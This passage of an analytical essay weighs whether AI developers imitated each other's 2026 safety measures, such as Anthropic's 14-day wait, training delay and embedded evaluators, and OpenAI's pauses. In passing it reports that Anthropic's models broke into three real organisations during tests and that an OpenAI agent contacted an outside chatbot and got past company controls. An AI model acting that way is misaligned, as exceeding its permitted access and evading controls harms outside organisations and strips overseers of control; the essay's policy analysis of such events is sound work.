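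The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the small part is close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that AI which builds its own successors would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, so six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. He compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85, when the driver should stop the car. He is right about the amount of time, but the waits might still be useful practice. Nobody has run a company under such a rule, and Anthropic will learn how to tell capability research from safety research before a law has to define them.

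Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, attacked the essay from the opposite side. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers let those incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asked who would control the officials in charge of the speed limit.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, its case for limits on superintelligence. OpenAI's essay includes a detailed proposal for industry standards, so work on it probably began before Amodei's was published, although the timing makes it look like a reply. Press accounts of it don't mention a matching delay or a waiting period.

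According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI will take a new unilateral step by publishing its progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. (A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better.) OpenAI won't learn what standards its rivals follow by publishing its own figures, but they will get some idea of how fast it is progressing. If they published theirs too, each company could see whether the others were slowing down.

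### Did rivals match the cheaper measures first?

One rival promised within a day to match the use of embedded evaluators, and a weaker version of the measure reached six companies in less than three weeks. No rival publicly matched OpenAI's September pause within weeks, or gave up a finished model because OpenAI had shelved one. Anthropic's training delay came two months later, which is a long time in this industry, and Amodei presented it as a step towards his own proposals.

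But only one of the easier measures on that list was clearly matched, and it differed from the pauses in other ways too. Anthropic described the evaluators in enough detail to copy and asked the rest of the industry to join in. OpenAI made no such request when it paused. It stopped because its own safeguards weren't good enough, so a rival that believed its own were fine had no reason to think the pause was relevant to it. Osgood would have told OpenAI to announce the step beforehand and invite a response. Since it didn't, we can infer little from the lack of a match about how rivals would have responded if it had.

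The 14-day wait will be a better test of the theory. It requires little sacrifice, Anthropic has described it precisely, and Amodei posted that he hoped the company's steps would "be useful to others". If OpenAI and Google adopt it by the spring while nobody delays a training run, that would be decent evidence that the size of the sacrifice matters. If nobody adopts the wait either, evaluators may have spread for reasons that had little to do with how small a sacrifice they required.

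### Imitation or a common cause

When two companies take similar steps a fortnight apart, the second may be copying the first, or both may be reacting to the same events. There were many such events in 2026. The July attack on Hugging Face frightened the industry, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

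Imitation is a poor explanation for the August pauses, because OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that had just disclosed break-ins by their own models, and each paused the kind of work that had gone wrong. Anthropic had good reason to halt its cybersecurity evaluations whatever OpenAI did. The case for imitation would be much stronger if Google or xAI had also paused without an incident of its own.

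Altman's promise about evaluators looks more like real copying, because he named the measure and said OpenAI would do the same, but the shock still mattered. Anthropic supplied a specific measure when OpenAI wanted one. It probably didn't persuade the company that something had to change, since Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion there for weeks. A developer that moved first in a calmer year might have got no response.

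Regulation is another possible cause. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. By the end of November, Lotz reported that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that expects a law gains by adopting a version of it early, because it can point to its own practice as a workable standard. Anthropic's voluntary steps follow the principles Amodei wants Congress to adopt, and he calls them first steps towards that framework. The accord of 29 September is the clearest case. Six companies signed the same document on the same day at the White House, which is evidence of the government's power to convene them but almost no evidence of whether Meta was following Anthropic's example.

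Anthropic's share offering could help explain its promise of evaluators in the September essay, but it explains the training delay less well. The company had already filed a confidential draft with regulators by the time of the essay, so the promise could have reassured future investors as well as the public. It listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion according to UA.News, and the training delay came 11 days later. Anthropic still had an interest in the share price, which had dipped below the offer price the week before, but delaying its next product seems unlikely to support the price. A more plausible worry is that having public shareholders may make it harder to extend the delay in January if the price falls.

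The leading developer also has an interest in slowing everyone down. Lotz describes Anthropic as being at the forefront of development, and whoever is ahead gains from a rule that preserves the current ranking. This explains why a leader would want a law, and it gives followers a reason to be suspicious, as Le Pogam was. It doesn't explain why a leader would delay its own training while Google kept releasing models, because that shrinks the lead it supposedly wants to protect. The simplest reading is that Anthropic's managers are worried about the danger and would also benefit from the law they propose. A rival can't tell from the delay alone how much each consideration influenced them.

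The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's call for shared standards. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI would benefit from shared standards whether it mainly feared superintelligence or competition from Google.

### Which promises the companies kept

OpenAI did what it said in August, but the pause was short and the improvement didn't last. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and on 20 September the agent that contacted the outside chatbot got past the company's controls. During the pause, engineers had either fixed too little or fixed the wrong things. OpenAI responded by stopping a much wider range of work, which is at least what a company that took its promises seriously would do.

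OpenAI's September pause is harder to judge because it had no fixed length. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Only OpenAI can say when it feels confident, so outsiders can't tell whether it waited long enough.

Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, and OpenAI has also signed agreements with them. thezvi's complaint about evaluators' access applies to both companies, but he is one commentator, and the evaluators are better placed to say what they can't see. Their access can be imperfect and still be useful, but it needs to cover the research a company would most want to hide, which is also where the intellectual property is.

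Anthropic's delay can't fail before January, when the company must either start pre-training or explain why it isn't ready. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on security. An extension that costs more than the first six weeks would be better evidence of sincerity than anything the company did in November, because its investors will have had time to calculate the loss. The 14-day wait can't be tested until some time in 2027, when a model that starts pre-training in January would be finished. The evaluators Anthropic has already let in are best placed to check that nobody uses the model early.
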